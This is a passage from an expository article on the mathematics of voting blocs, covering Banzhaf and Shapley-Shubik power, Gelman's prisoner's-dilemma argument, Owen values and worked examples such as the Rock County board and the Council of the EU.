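| C. One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| D. Three blocs of three | 0.250 | | 0.250 |

Starting from A, three voters gain influence by forming a bloc, which leads to C. The other six then have only 0.156 each, which they can raise to 0.250 by forming two blocs of their own. This leads to D, however, where all nine voters have less influence than they had in A.

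The same loss occurs in large bodies. If all $n$ members form blocs of size $b$, there are $n/b$ blocs, and each member's influence is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi b}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (n/b)}} = \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

When members form equal blocs, each has an influence of about $0.64/\sqrt{n}$ (Gelman prints 0.65, a small rounding error). Without blocs the figure is $0.80/\sqrt{n}$, so everyone loses about a fifth of their influence. The size of the blocs doesn't affect this result, as long as the blocs are fairly large and there are fairly many of them. With 99 members in nine blocs of eleven, for example, each has an influence of 0.067 instead of 0.080.

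Adding more levels of blocs reduces each voter's influence further. Suppose 6,561 voters form blocs of three, these blocs form larger blocs of three, and so on through eight levels. A voter is critical only if the other two votes are split at every level, which has probability $(1/2)^8 = 1/256$. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count?*, compare this with about 1/102 under plain majority rule. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) gives the general condition for multiplying power across levels in this way. The condition, called balance, is that a set of voters can win exactly when everyone else together cannot.

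*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) describes arrangement D as a single voting rule in which a side wins if it has at least two voters in at least two of the three groups. The paper calls a rule Banzhaf-fair if every voter has the same Banzhaf power. Both A and D meet this definition, but each of the nine voters has less influence in D.

### Why plain majority gives the most influence

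Average influence is lower in each of Gelman's arrangements with blocs than it is without blocs. Under random voting, no system of blocs can raise the average above its level under plain majority rule. The proof uses the probability that a voter is *satisfied*, meaning that the outcome matches the voter's vote.

1. A voter is always satisfied when critical, and half of the time otherwise. This gives Penrose's relation between the two probabilities:

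$$\text{power} = 2 \times \text{probability of being satisfied} - 1.$$

2. Average power is therefore highest when the expected number of satisfied voters is highest.
3. If $k$ people want a proposal to pass and $n-k$ want it to fail, passing it satisfies $k$ and rejecting it satisfies $n-k$. The most people are satisfied when the larger side wins.
4. Plain majority rule makes the larger side win every time. Any system of blocs, however many levels it has, is also a way of turning the $n$ voters' opinions into an outcome, so it can't satisfy more people on average.

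Gelman uses this argument too, but his equation 3 contains a misprint. It gives power as half the probability of being satisfied, minus 1, which would make everyone's power negative. It should be twice the probability, minus 1.

The proof also shows why influence is lost. In arrangement D, four voters can defeat five if the four are two members of one bloc and two of another. This happens in 27 of the 512 possible divisions when the four want to pass a proposal, and in another 27 when they want to stop one. In each of these 54 divisions, the satisfied voters are outnumbered by one, whereas the opposite outcome would have put them ahead by one. The total of the nine voters' powers therefore falls by $54 \times 2/512$, or 0.21, which is exactly the difference between arrangement A's total of 2.46 and arrangement D's 2.25.

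Gelman and Katz give another proof of the theorem. If voters switch from no to yes one at a time, in any order, the outcome changes at most once, and the voter whose switch changes it is critical. Under random voting, an even split is the most likely division of the other voters, and under simple majority rule a vote is critical only in that case. Blocs make some votes critical when the body is unevenly divided, but they make fewer votes critical in the more common even splits.

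The theorem compares bloc systems with plain majority rule, so it doesn't rule out a general gain in a body that starts from a higher quota. In a 2006 example from Felsenthal and Machover, five voters need four yes votes to pass a motion, and each has a power of 1/4. If three of them form a bloc that decides its vote by majority, their power rises to 3/8 each, while the other two keep their 1/4. The bloc brings the rule closer to a simple majority, so nobody loses power.

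The effect is even larger when a proposal needs everyone's agreement. Each of nine voters then has a power of 1/256. If they form three blocs of three that decide by majority, each voter has 1/8. Felsenthal and Machover show that a single bloc in such a body helps outsiders more than its own members, so members of a large bloc gain by leaving it. Blocs of three and five are the only ones whose members don't gain by leaving. However, members give up their individual vetoes when they join a bloc, so someone who wanted unanimity for protection might not consider the added power a gain.

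### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Gelman argues that forming blocs has this structure, though unusually the selfish act is to work together in a bloc, while staying alone serves the whole body. His argument has four premises.

1. Members want as much voting power as possible and know nothing about how the others will vote.
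2. Joining a bloc increases a member's power, whatever the other members do.
3. Blocs reduce the power of outsiders, who respond by forming blocs too.
4. When everyone is in a bloc, everyone has less power than they had at the start.

The second premise does not always hold. In the legislature with two blocs of 40, a bloc member who leaves and votes alone increases their power from 0.063 to 0.084. On the nine-member board with blocs of 4, 4 and 1, the member who votes alone has a power of 0.5, and joining either bloc would reduce it to 0.375. Unlike a prisoner's choice, joining a bloc also requires partners. The third premise fails when a bloc has a majority. In arrangement B, the four outsiders have no power, and forming their own bloc would not give them any.

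The dilemma is therefore one possible path, from A through C to D. Members take it only if they are short-sighted. The three who form the first bloc raise their power from 0.273 to 0.391, but if they expected the other six to respond, they would foresee it falling to 0.250.

In D, the three blocs can also merge into one bloc of nine that decides by majority. As Gelman points out, this has the same result as having no blocs, so everyone's power returns to 0.273. All nine gain from the merger, so it requires only that they all agree. But nothing then stops three of them from forming a bloc again, which can restart the cycle.

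Gelman conjectures from this cycle that no arrangement of blocs will last if members keep making whatever change immediately increases their power. He doesn't prove this, and says a proof would need to specify which changes are possible and what the members want. The cycle doesn't rule out a stable arrangement outside it.

Felsenthal and Machover call the analogy with the prisoner's dilemma "incomplete" and argue that stable blocs do exist. On the nine-member board, a bloc of any size from three to seven benefits its members. Blocs of three or four are unsafe because the outsiders can form a majority and take away all their power. In a bloc of six or seven, five members can expel the rest and raise their own power from 0.3125 to 0.375. A bloc of five avoids both problems. The same reasoning gives a stable bloc of just over half the members in any body larger than three that decides by simple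 majority. In a legislature of 100, this bloc would have 51 members, each with an influence of 0.112. Members of a bloc of 13 would each have more influence, 0.188, but their bloc would be much less safe.

Even the bloc of five holds together only if its members think ahead. Three of them could form an inner bloc and raise their power from 0.375 to 0.5. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the three would hold back, since the other two could leave and form a new majority with three of the outsiders. Gelman's conjecture assumes short-sighted members, who would not think that far ahead, so the example does not refute it.

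Another weakness is that Felsenthal and Machover consider only blocs whose members have equal power. The four outsiders have no power to lose, so they could offer one of the five extra weight in a new bloc with the internal rule $[4; 3,1,1,1,1]$. This bloc would control the board, and the defector's power would rise from 0.375 to 0.875, while each outsider's would rise from 0 to 0.125. The original bloc of five is therefore unstable if members can bargain over internal rules, which gives Gelman's conjecture some support without proving it.

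Blocs can also last when members care about the decisions themselves and not about voting power. *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties* (Eguia 2006) proves that stable arrangements of blocs exist in a model of this kind. His later *Endogenous Parties in an Assembly* models repeated voting and finds that permanent blocs form in a simplified assembly, and that there must be two small ones, one on each side of the ideological divide. These results don't settle a conjecture about members who want only power, but they show that that assumption matters a great deal.

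### Groups that already exist

The prisoner's dilemma fits better when the groups are fixed and each decides only whether to vote as one. Kikuchi and Koriyama analyse this choice in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022). Each group has a number of votes and a rule for dividing them between two options after its members have voted. Under *winner-take-all*, the option most members prefer gets all the group's votes. Under the *proportional rule*, the group divides its votes in proportion to its members' votes. For parties in a parliament, winner-take-all means party discipline, and the proportional rule roughly means a free vote.

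In Kikuchi and Koriyama's model, a group's payoff is the expected share of its members who are satisfied, minus the expected share who are not. Under random voting, this equals the members' average Banzhaf power. The model also covers groups whose members tend to agree, groups that lean towards one side, and opinions that are correlated across groups.

Winner-take-all is best for each group, whatever the other groups do. If most of a group's members prefer yes, giving yes more of the group's votes can never make yes less likely to win, so the group should give yes all of them.

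The second is that if no group has half of the votes, some other set of rules would be better for every group than winner-take-all. Groups get the most out of joint decisions only if the rules take account of how strongly each group leans. Suppose that one group is almost unanimous for yes, another is narrowly for no, and the rest are evenly divided. An efficient rule that gives both groups some weight chooses yes. If the first group is instead narrowly for yes and the second is almost unanimous for no, the rule chooses no. Winner-take-all gives the same result in both cases, because the same groups vote yes.

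The alternative that benefits every group need not be a free vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama give an example with three American states and their electoral votes, assuming that all margins of victory within a state are equally likely.

| State | Electoral votes | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Direct popular vote | A rule that benefits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
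| New York | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two of the three states win together, so Wyoming is as powerful as Florida. It would lose almost all of that power under the proportional rule or a popular vote. The last column shows the figures if the three states' percentage margins count equally. Florida and New York would then each split most of their votes evenly and let only about three depend on the result. Either state seems unlikely to agree to this when it could do better under the proportional rule, so we can't tell which agreement they would reach just from knowing that everyone could gain.

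When there are many groups and no overall lean towards either side, every group does better if all use the proportional rule than if all use winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama's calculations for the whole Electoral College give the same result.

They remark that Gelman's claims all rest on examples. This is a little unfair, since the theorem about average influence is general. But average influence can rise while some groups lose influence, as Wyoming would, whereas their theorem is about a change that benefits every group.

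### Deputies who changed party

The theory assumes that people seek voting power, but William Riker's 1959 study of the French National Assembly found no sign that deputies changed party to gain it. His measure of individual influence was poor. *Voting Power and Parliamentary Defections* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) repeated the test with the Banzhaf measure and the product rule, treating each party as a bloc that decided by majority.

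At the start of the period the Assembly had 626 deputies, in ten parties of between 13 and 105 members and three single-member blocs. Its composition changed 42 times in 1953 and 1954, and 35 of these changes involved deputies changing blocs. Felsenthal and Machover list 39 separate moves, some by several deputies together. The deputies who moved lost power in 29 of these moves and gained power in ten. In 16 of the 29, a deputy left a party to sit alone and lost between 69 and 92 per cent of their power. For example, the power of one deputy who left the fourth-largest party fell from 0.0267 to 0.0032.

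A deputy's power rose with every move to a larger bloc and fell with every move to a smaller one. As in Luther Martin's House, members of larger blocs had more influence, so the study in effect tested whether deputies moved to larger parties, and mostly they did not. In a parliament with few parties, moving to a smaller party can increase a member's power. If a member of the largest party in $[51; 50,49,1]$ joins the member who sits alone, the game becomes $[51; 49,49,2]$, and the mover's power rises from 0.084 to 0.25.

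Felsenthal and Machover were not surprised by the negative result. Deputies could hardly have worked out these figures by intuition, and if they wanted power at all, they would have considered how the parties actually voted. They may also have moved for reasons of principle or personal gain. Leech and Leech add that few of Riker's movers came from the large, powerful parties and that two years is a short period. In 2006, Felsenthal and Machover called both Riker's study and their own inappropriate because neither had allowed for the governing coalition, which controlled a majority. If the coalition's parties voted together, the Assembly was a different game from the one either study had analysed.

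Felsenthal and Machover also re-examined 77 governing coalitions to see whether the parties in them had gained voting power by joining. In 51, the largest party was a dictator within the coalition. In another 19, at least one party lost power or became a dummy. Only seven left every party with at least as much power as it would have had alone. But when no party has a majority, some coalition has to form whether or not its members gain voting power. Felsenthal and Machover think voting power may matter more on company boards and in international organisations, where members are free not to form blocs. Agreements to vote together there are often unspoken and hard to detect, however.

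## Blocs competing for a share of a prize

Few of the 77 governing coalitions that Felsenthal and Machover examined gave every partner at least as much voting power as it would have had alone. The parties may have joined to get a share of the ministries instead. The Shapley-Shubik index is more suitable than the Banzhaf measure for dividing a prize of this kind.

It is also easier to tell whether a bloc benefits its members. Felsenthal and Machover compare a prize to coffee, which people can pour from a jug into several cups. If a bloc can expect more than the total its members could expect separately, the members can divide the difference so that everyone gains. If it can expect less, at least one of them must lose. The members all want the bloc to get the largest possible share, so they don't need an internal rule for deciding what they want and only have to agree on how to divide the share.

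### One bloc among equal members

Suppose that $w$ of a body's $n$ members form a bloc, the others vote separately, and a proposal passes by simple majority with quota $q$. The bloc's Shapley-Shubik index takes three steps to find:

1. The bloc and the $n-w$ other members make $n-w+1$ players. In a random ordering, the bloc is equally likely to be in any of the $n-w+1$ places, so the number of members ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-w$.
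2. The bloc is pivotal when the members ahead of it have fewer than $q$ votes but at least $q-w$. There are $w$ such numbers, from $q-w$ to $q-1$.
3. If the bloc is smaller than a majority, all of these numbers can occur. Hence

$$\text{Shapley-Shubik index of the bloc} = \frac{w}{n-w+1}.$$

Without the bloc, the same members would have $w/n$ between them. On the nine-member board, three members raise their joint share from 3/9 to 3/7 by forming a bloc.

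If the bloc divides its share equally, each member gets $1/(n-w+1)$, which rises with every new member. In a legislature of 100, a member's share is 0.010 with no blocs, 0.011 in a bloc of 13, and 0.020 in a bloc of 50 or 51. A bloc of 51 takes the whole prize, so adding more members reduces each member's share. A bloc of 13 gave its members the most influence in the same legislature, but members who want a prize should keep recruiting until they have a bare majority. In 1962 William Riker made it the central principle of his theory of coalitions that players dividing a fixed prize form coalitions just large enough to win.

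### Two cities on a county board

When two groups could each form a bloc, each has to consider what the other will do. Philip Straffin's 1977 example is the board of Rock County, Wisconsin, which had 40 members and needed 21 votes to pass a proposal. Fourteen members came from the city of Janesville, eleven from Beloit, and fifteen from the rest of the county. Suppose the board is dividing money for roads, and each city can either unite its members in a bloc or let them vote separately.

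The formula applies when only one city's members vote as a bloc. If Janesville's members do, their bloc has an index of 14/27, or 0.519. The other 26 members share the remaining 13/27 equally, so Beloit's eleven have a total of 0.204. If only Beloit's members vote as a bloc, their index is 11/30, or 0.367, and Janesville's fourteen have a total of 0.306.

If both unite, there are 17 players, and the two blocs can take their places in an ordering in $17 \times 16 = 272$ equally likely ways. Beloit is pivotal in two kinds of ordering:

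- Janesville is ahead of Beloit, along with at most six of the fifteen other members. When $k$ others are ahead, Janesville can be in any of $k+1$ places among them. This gives $1 + 2 + \cdots + 7 = 28$ ways.
- Janesville is behind Beloit, and at least ten of the others are ahead. When $k$ others are ahead, Janesville has $16-k$ possible places. This gives $6 + 5 + \cdots + 1 = 21$ ways.

Beloit's index is therefore 49/272, or 0.180. The same count for Janesville gives 100/272, or 0.368.

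| Cities that unite | Janesville's 14 | Beloit's 11 | The other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.350 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Janesville only | 0.519 | 0.204 | 0.278 |
| Beloit only | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| Both | 0.368 | 0.180 | 0.452 |

Janesville gains by uniting whatever Beloit does. Beloit would gain by uniting only if Janesville stayed divided. Since it can expect Janesville to unite, Beloit does better to stay divided and keep a share of 0.204. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because Janesville ends up with much more than it had when neither city was united. If Beloit also unites, both cities' shares fall and the fifteen other members gain.

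The numerators 49 and 100 are the squares of 7 and 10, the number of votes Janesville and Beloit each need to reach a majority. Each city's numerator is the square of the other city's shortfall. The same pattern holds in any even-sized body with simple majority if two blocs have a majority together but neither has one alone. Beloit's own size affects its share only by changing how many members are left outside the two blocs.

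If the board were voting on a policy that affects everyone, Beloit should unite once Janesville has. Suppose that members vote at random and that a united city casts all its votes with its majority, tossing a coin to break ties. A Beloit member then has an influence of 0.003 if Beloit stays divided and 0.056 if it unites. If Beloit stays divided, the 26 separate members usually split too evenly to outvote Janesville, which decides 99 per cent of outcomes, so a single Beloit vote almost never matters. When the board divides money, however, Janesville still needs seven more votes and has to offer something for them. The eleven Beloit members can expect more from those offers separately than as a bloc.

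The example allows each city only two choices, but the cities could also unite with each other. Together they have 25 members, enough to take the whole prize, which is 0.278 more than their combined share when only Janesville unites. Both would gain if they agreed on how to divide the difference.

### Annexing votes and pooling them

Beloit's members are considering a voluntary bloc, so they compare its share with the total they would have separately. Felsenthal and Machover use the term *annexation* for a different case, in which one voter takes over the votes of others and uses them for its own purposes, as when a shareholder buys other people's shares. The annexer only wants the combined votes to be worth more than its own votes were, regardless of what the former owners have lost.

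The *paradox of size* occurs when a bloc has less power than its members had combined when separate. This happens to Beloit under the Shapley-Shubik index when Janesville is also united. It can also happen without a rival bloc. If the nine-member board requires unanimity, three members who form a bloc lower their joint share from 3/9 to 1/7 because they replace three vetoes with one.

Felsenthal and Machover write that every halfway reasonable measure shows this effect, and they see nothing paradoxical in it, since people can sometimes achieve more separately than together. The Banzhaf measure never shows it for a bloc of two, whose power always equals the sum of its members' separate powers, but it can for larger blocs. In the six-member body described earlier, for example, three members' powers added up to 15/16 before they formed a bloc, and the bloc's power was 7/8.

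The *bloc paradox* occurs when annexation lowers the annexer's own power. This would be strange, since extra votes can hardly weaken someone's bargaining position, so Felsenthal and Machover reject any index of prize shares that shows it. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, annexation never lowers the annexer's power, and always raises it if at least one of the annexed voters had some power. The paradox does occur under the Banzhaf index, though not under the Banzhaf measure, and under the less common Deegan-Packel, Johnston and Holler indices.

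For example, suppose a body of sixteen members needs eleven yes votes, and has a bloc of six, a bloc of five and five members who vote separately. If the bloc of six annexes the vote of one separate member, the game changes from $[11; 6,5,1,1,1,1,1]$ to $[11; 7,5,1,1,1,1]$.

| Power of the annexer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 33/64 = 0.516 | 34/64 = 0.531 |
| Banzhaf index | 33/69 = 0.478 | 17/36 = 0.472 |
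| Shapley-Shubik index | 22/42 = 0.524 | 16/30 = 0.533 |

The annexer gains influence, but so do the four members who still vote separately. Before the annexation, the bloc of six needed all five separate members to reach eleven votes without the bloc of five. The bloc of seven needs only the remaining four. Each of the four is now critical twice as often, with probability 1/32 instead of 1/64. The annexer's measure rises by 3.0 per cent, but the sum of everyone's measures rises by 4.3 per cent, so the annexer's index falls. Someone who read the index as a share of a prize would wrongly advise the bloc to refuse a free extra vote.

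### The Mediterranean bloc

The dispute over a bloc of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece in the fifteen-member Council of the European Union arose from the same misreading. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Garrett and Tsebelis added up the four countries' Banzhaf indices as if they were shares of a prize.

| | Four countries separately, total | As a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 0.322 | 0.247 |
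| Banzhaf measure | 0.325 | 0.356 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | about 0.32 | 0.441 |

The bloc's Banzhaf index falls because the other eleven countries' measures rise more than the bloc's. Those eleven measures add up to about 1.08 in the bloc game, compared with 0.69 when all fifteen countries vote separately.

Garrett and Tsebelis seem to have been asking whether the bloc would get a larger share of a prize. The Shapley-Shubik index measures this, and it shows that the bloc would, by a wide margin. The bloc has 28 of the Council's 87 votes. The other countries have 59, three short of the quota of 62, so the four countries together have a veto that none of them has alone. The bloc therefore makes sense whether the governments want influence or a prize.

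Felsenthal and Machover also found an error in Lane and Mæland's original study, which used the bloc game to compare the outsiders' power before and after the bloc formed. That comparison is correct only if the bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no, but a bloc that needs yes votes from three of its four members votes yes with probability 5/16. If the four countries have equal votes and no lottery to break ties, no quota makes yes and no equally likely. Unequal votes can make them so. For example, if Italy had two votes inside the bloc, the others had one each, and a yes needed three votes, the bloc would vote yes exactly half the time.

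### Tests for the power of a bloc

The paradoxes suggest judging measures of power by deciding what any sensible measure should imply about blocs and rejecting those that imply something else. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) consider three requirements that a measure might have to meet for every bloc, and accept only one.

They reject the requirement that a bloc have at least as much power as its members had in total before forming it. Members of a bloc can no longer act separately, and an extra vote often adds less to a large group than to a small one.

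They also reject the opposite requirement, that a bloc never have more than this total. When three voters must all agree to pass a proposal, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but a bloc of all three has a measure of 1. The three lose nothing by giving up the freedom to disagree, because each was critical only when the other two both voted yes. The Shapley-Shubik index can rise in the same way. Suppose an eight-member body needs two yes votes to put an item on its agenda, and six members vote in pairs while two vote separately. The two separate members have an index of 1/20 each, or 1/10 together. If they form a fourth pair, that pair has an index of 1/4.

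Abizadeh and Vetta accept the requirement that a bloc have at least as much power as its most powerful member had alone. A measure that meets this requirement can't produce the bloc paradox. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index both meet it, and so does their own recursive measure, which credits voters for partial contributions to an outcome.

Abizadeh and Vetta then propose stricter limits for blocs that include a voter with a veto. If that voter opposes a proposal, it fails, and further no votes from the rest of the bloc add nothing. They argue that such a bloc should therefore have no more power than its members had in total. A weaker version applies only if every member has a veto. (They apply the same limits to voters who can pass a proposal alone.)

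The Banzhaf measure fails even the weaker version, since each of the three voters who had to agree had a veto. The Shapley-Shubik index passes the weaker version but fails the stronger one. In the game $[3; 2,1,1]$, A has a veto and an index of 2/3, and B has an index of 1/6. Together they can pass anything without C, so their bloc has an index of 1, more than the 5/6 sum of their separate indices.

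Two further tests concern voters with vetoes. First, a voter with a veto who belongs to a winning set of $s$ voters should have at least $1/s$ of a dictator's power. The Banzhaf measure fails this test when three voters must all agree, because it gives each of them 1/4, which is less than 1/3. Second, adding a voter with a veto shouldn't change the ratios between the other voters' power to help pass proposals. The Shapley-Shubik index fails this test. In $[3; 2,1,1]$, A's index is four times B's, but if a fourth voter with a veto joins, A has 5/12 and B has 1/12, so A's index becomes five times B's.

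| Requirement | Banzhaf measure | Shapley-Shubik index | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc has at least the power of its strongest member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bloc in which everyone has a veto has at most its members' total | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bloc in which someone has a veto has at most its members' total | No | No | Yes |
| A voter with a veto has at least $1/s$ of a dictator's power | No | Yes | Yes |
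| A new voter with a veto doesn't change the others' relative power | Yes | No | Yes |

The failures are less damaging than they look. Two of the tests compare a bloc's power with the total of its members' powers, but a total of Banzhaf measures isn't the probability of anything. The test of minimum power also assumes that $s$ voters can divide a dictator's power among themselves, but only a prize can be divided that way, not influence. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, when A and B shut C out, C's share of the prize has to go to someone, so a test that forbids A and B from gaining it can't apply to shares of a prize.

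Abizadeh and Vetta make a similar distinction when they reject Felsenthal and Machover's test, which requires a voter with a veto to have at least $1/s$ of the total power. They argue that this test concerns what a vote is worth to someone else, since an outsider who wants to bribe as few voters as possible must always bribe the one with the veto. Suppose that a proposal needs the support of A, and also of either B or at least four of seven other members. The outsider would bribe A and B, so $s$ is 2 and A's share should be at least half. A's Shapley-Shubik index is 0.639, but A's Banzhaf index is 0.485. This is another reason not to use the Banzhaf index to predict how people will divide a prize.

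The recursive measure passes every test in the table, but its designers also chose the tests. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, they claim only that such tests can rule out unreasonable measures. They say a measure also needs a convincing account of what it measures, and that nobody has yet found a set of well-justified requirements that only one measure meets.

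### Dividing a bloc's share among its members

A bloc that wins part of a prize still has to divide it among its members. In Guillermo Owen's two-level model of bargaining, they divide it according to what they could have obtained by leaving. His solution, the *Owen value*, extends the Shapley-Shubik index. A member's Owen value is the share of orderings in which that member is pivotal, counting only orderings that keep the members of each bloc together.

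On the nine-member board with blocs of 4, 3 and 2, any two blocs can win, so the bloc that comes second in an ordering always contains the pivotal member. Each bloc comes second in a third of the orderings, and each of its members is then equally likely to cast the fifth yes vote. The Owen value is therefore 1/12 for each member of the bloc of four, 1/9 for each member of the bloc of three, and 1/6 for each member of the bloc of two.

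Bargaining inside the pair gives the same result. If one member left and the other took no part, the one who left would face the game $[5; 4,3,1]$ and expect a share of 1/6. The pair together can expect 1/3. If the two members join one at a time, in either order, and each receives what they add, the first gets 1/6 and the second gets the remaining 1/6.

In an equal-vote body, members of the same bloc can expect the same from leaving it, so the Owen value divides the bloc's index equally among them. In his study of French deputies, Riker divided each party's index by its number of deputies. This misstates a deputy's influence, but it is the right calculation if the parties were competing for a prize and shared it according to the Owen value.

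Owen also devised a version based on the Banzhaf measure. Each of the other blocs votes as a unit, with yes and no equally likely, while the members of the voter's own bloc vote separately and at random. A member of the bloc of three is critical when the other members cast exactly four yes votes. This happens if the pair and both colleagues vote yes and the bloc of four votes no, or if only the bloc of four votes yes. Each case has probability 1/16, so the member's value is 1/8.

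| Bloc | Owen value of each member | Banzhaf version | Bloc's Banzhaf measure divided equally | Indirect power under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | 0.083 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 3 members | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 2 members | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The members' Owen values add up to their bloc's share, which is 1/3 for each bloc. The Banzhaf version lacks this property, since each bloc has a measure of 1/2 but the members' values add up to 0.75, 0.375 and 0.5 in the three blocs. It also does not always equal indirect power. If the bloc of three decides by majority, a member is critical inside it when the two colleagues disagree, but in the Banzhaf version the same member is critical only when the colleagues agree. The Banzhaf version therefore describes members who can vote against their bloc, not members who must follow a joint decision.

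The Owen value differs from equal division when a bloc's members are themselves unequal, as parties in a governing coalition usually are. Suppose the board has parties of 3, 2, 2 and 2 members, and the largest forms a coalition with one of the others. Together they have five votes and take the whole prize. If the largest party left and its partner took no part, the largest party would play $[5; 3,2,2]$ and could expect 2/3 of the prize. If instead the smaller partner left and the largest party took no part, the smaller partner would play $[5; 2,2,2]$ and could expect 1/3. These shares add up to the whole prize, so they are the two parties' Owen values.

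With six ministries, the larger party would get four and the smaller party two, whereas equal division would give them three each. The Banzhaf version gives the parties 3/4 and 1/4, the same as their Banzhaf measures before they formed the coalition. When only one bloc forms, its members' values never change in this version, because they and everyone else still vote separately.

In practice, parties in coalition governments tend to divide ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, a pattern political scientists call Gamson's law. Small parties often get slightly more than their share. The larger party here has an Owen value of 2/3, which is more than its three fifths of the coalition's seats. The Owen value is therefore a better guide to what each party could threaten to obtain elsewhere than to the agreement the two are likely to reach.

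## When members do not always vote together

A bloc of three counts as one player only if its members never vote against each other. A voting record can show that they never have, but not what the other two would do if one of them changed their mind, because that depends on why the three vote alike.

### Why members vote alike

The members may have made a deal to vote together. Gelman describes a bloc this way, as a binding agreement to give every vote to whichever side wins inside the group. They may instead want the same things, as three delegates might if their towns depend on the same factory. Or someone outside the body may tell them how to vote, as a government instructs its delegates.

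Only the agreement fits the two-stage model, in which members form independent opinions, vote among themselves and then all follow the result. A member who changes sides in a close internal vote changes three votes on the board. Delegates who merely share preferences hold no internal vote, so one who changes sides changes one vote. Delegates under instructions change none, because their opinions do not affect how they vote.

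Suppose that each bloc on the nine-member board with blocs of 3, 3, 2 and 1 has always voted together. If a bloc of three follows its own majority, each of its members has an influence of 0.25. If its members merely share preferences, one of them can change the result only when the other eight members of the board split four to four. That requires the member's two colleagues and the pair to vote one way, and the other bloc of three and the member who votes alone to vote the other way. This occurs in two of the sixteen ways those four groups can vote, which gives the member an influence of 0.125.

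| Why the three vote alike | Votes that move if one member changes sides | Influence of each member |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to follow their majority | Three if the other two disagree, otherwise none | 0.25 |
| Shared preferences | One | 0.125 |
| Instructions from outside | None | 0 |

The bloc's Banzhaf measure is 1/2 in every row. When an outsider instructs the bloc's members how to vote, that power belongs to the outsider, as it would to a shareholder who had bought other people's votes. An outsider who instructs both a bloc of three and the pair has five votes and controls the board, so treating the two groups as separate players would be a mistake.

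Votes alone seldom reveal which case applies. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, models a "collective bias", a common leaning that varies from proposal to proposal. He points out that shared values, tradition, economic interest, one person's influence over the media and pressure from a powerful group all lead to the same mathematical model. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) likewise interprets its estimate of how strongly a group's members tend to vote alike as a sign of either ideological cohesion or social influence. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a meeting before the vote or members voting against views they have stated in public.

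### What power a like-minded group has

For three members who merely agree, the measure of 1/2 is the probability that the result would change if all three changed their minds together, which no single member can make happen.

Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, distinguishes two quantities that are equal when votes are independent. A voter's *absolute influence* is the probability that changing their vote, with all others fixed, changes the result. Their *conditional influence* is how much more likely a proposal is to pass when they vote yes than when they vote no. A member of the like-minded three has an absolute influence of 1/8 but a conditional influence of 1/2, because the other two vote yes whenever that member does.

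A member's absolute and conditional influence can differ widely even without blocs. In Straffin's model, where all nine members share one unknown probability of voting yes, each has an absolute influence of 1/9 and a conditional influence of 5/9.

Gelman and colleagues, in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define power as the effect of changing one's own vote and exclude whatever that vote reveals about the others. This seems right for influence, but it gives strange results when votes are not independent. *Discussion topic*, an unsigned workshop note from the London School of Economics, gives the example of five voters under majority rule who never split three to two. No vote is ever critical, so each voter's measured power is zero, although the five together decide everything. Counting how often voters get their way is no better, since a dummy who shares a dictator's opinions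 succeeds as often as the dictator. The note suggests that the usual concept of power may be "too individualistic" for such cases. We can still say how often a like-minded group's shared opinion settles the result, but we can't divide that figure into amounts of influence for its members.

### One vote in ten against the bloc

Members who agree to vote together may break that agreement. If blocs of 3, 3, 2 and 1 always vote together, the member in the bloc of 1 is a dummy because the other eight can never cast exactly four yes votes. Now suppose each bloc is equally likely to favour yes or no, and each member independently votes against the bloc's position one time in ten.

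1. The pair splits when exactly one of its members breaks ranks, which has probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Otherwise it casts no yes votes or two, with probability 0.41 each.
2. A bloc of three splits with probability $3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. It therefore casts one yes vote or two with probability 0.135 each, and none or three with probability 0.365 each.
3. Together the two blocs of three cast three yes votes with probability $2(0.365^2 + 0.135^2) = 0.303$. They cast two with probability $2(0.365)(0.135) + 0.135^2 = 0.117$, and four with the same probability.
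4. To bring the total to four, the pair must add one yes vote to three, two to two, or none to four:

$$0.18 \times 0.303 + 0.41 \times 0.117 + 0.41 \times 0.117 = 0.150.$$

The loner's chance of being critical rises from 0 to 0.15, more than half of the 0.273 that every member has when all nine vote separately. It rises quickly because a single defection is often enough to make the loner critical. Under perfect discipline the other eight would cast three or five yes votes half of the time, and one defection by any of the five members on the larger side would change that to four. For a small defection rate $\varepsilon$, the loner's chance is therefore about $\tfrac12 \times 5\varepsilon = 2.5\varepsilon$.

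Defections also remove advantages. With blocs of 4, 4 and 1, the lone member decides half of all votes if members always vote with their bloc, but only about a quarter if they vote against it one time in ten.

| Chance that a member breaks ranks | Loner's chance, blocs of 3, 3, 2 and 1 | Loner's chance, blocs of 4, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.462 |
| 5% | 0.096 | 0.347 |
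| 10% | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| 20% | 0.204 | 0.203 |
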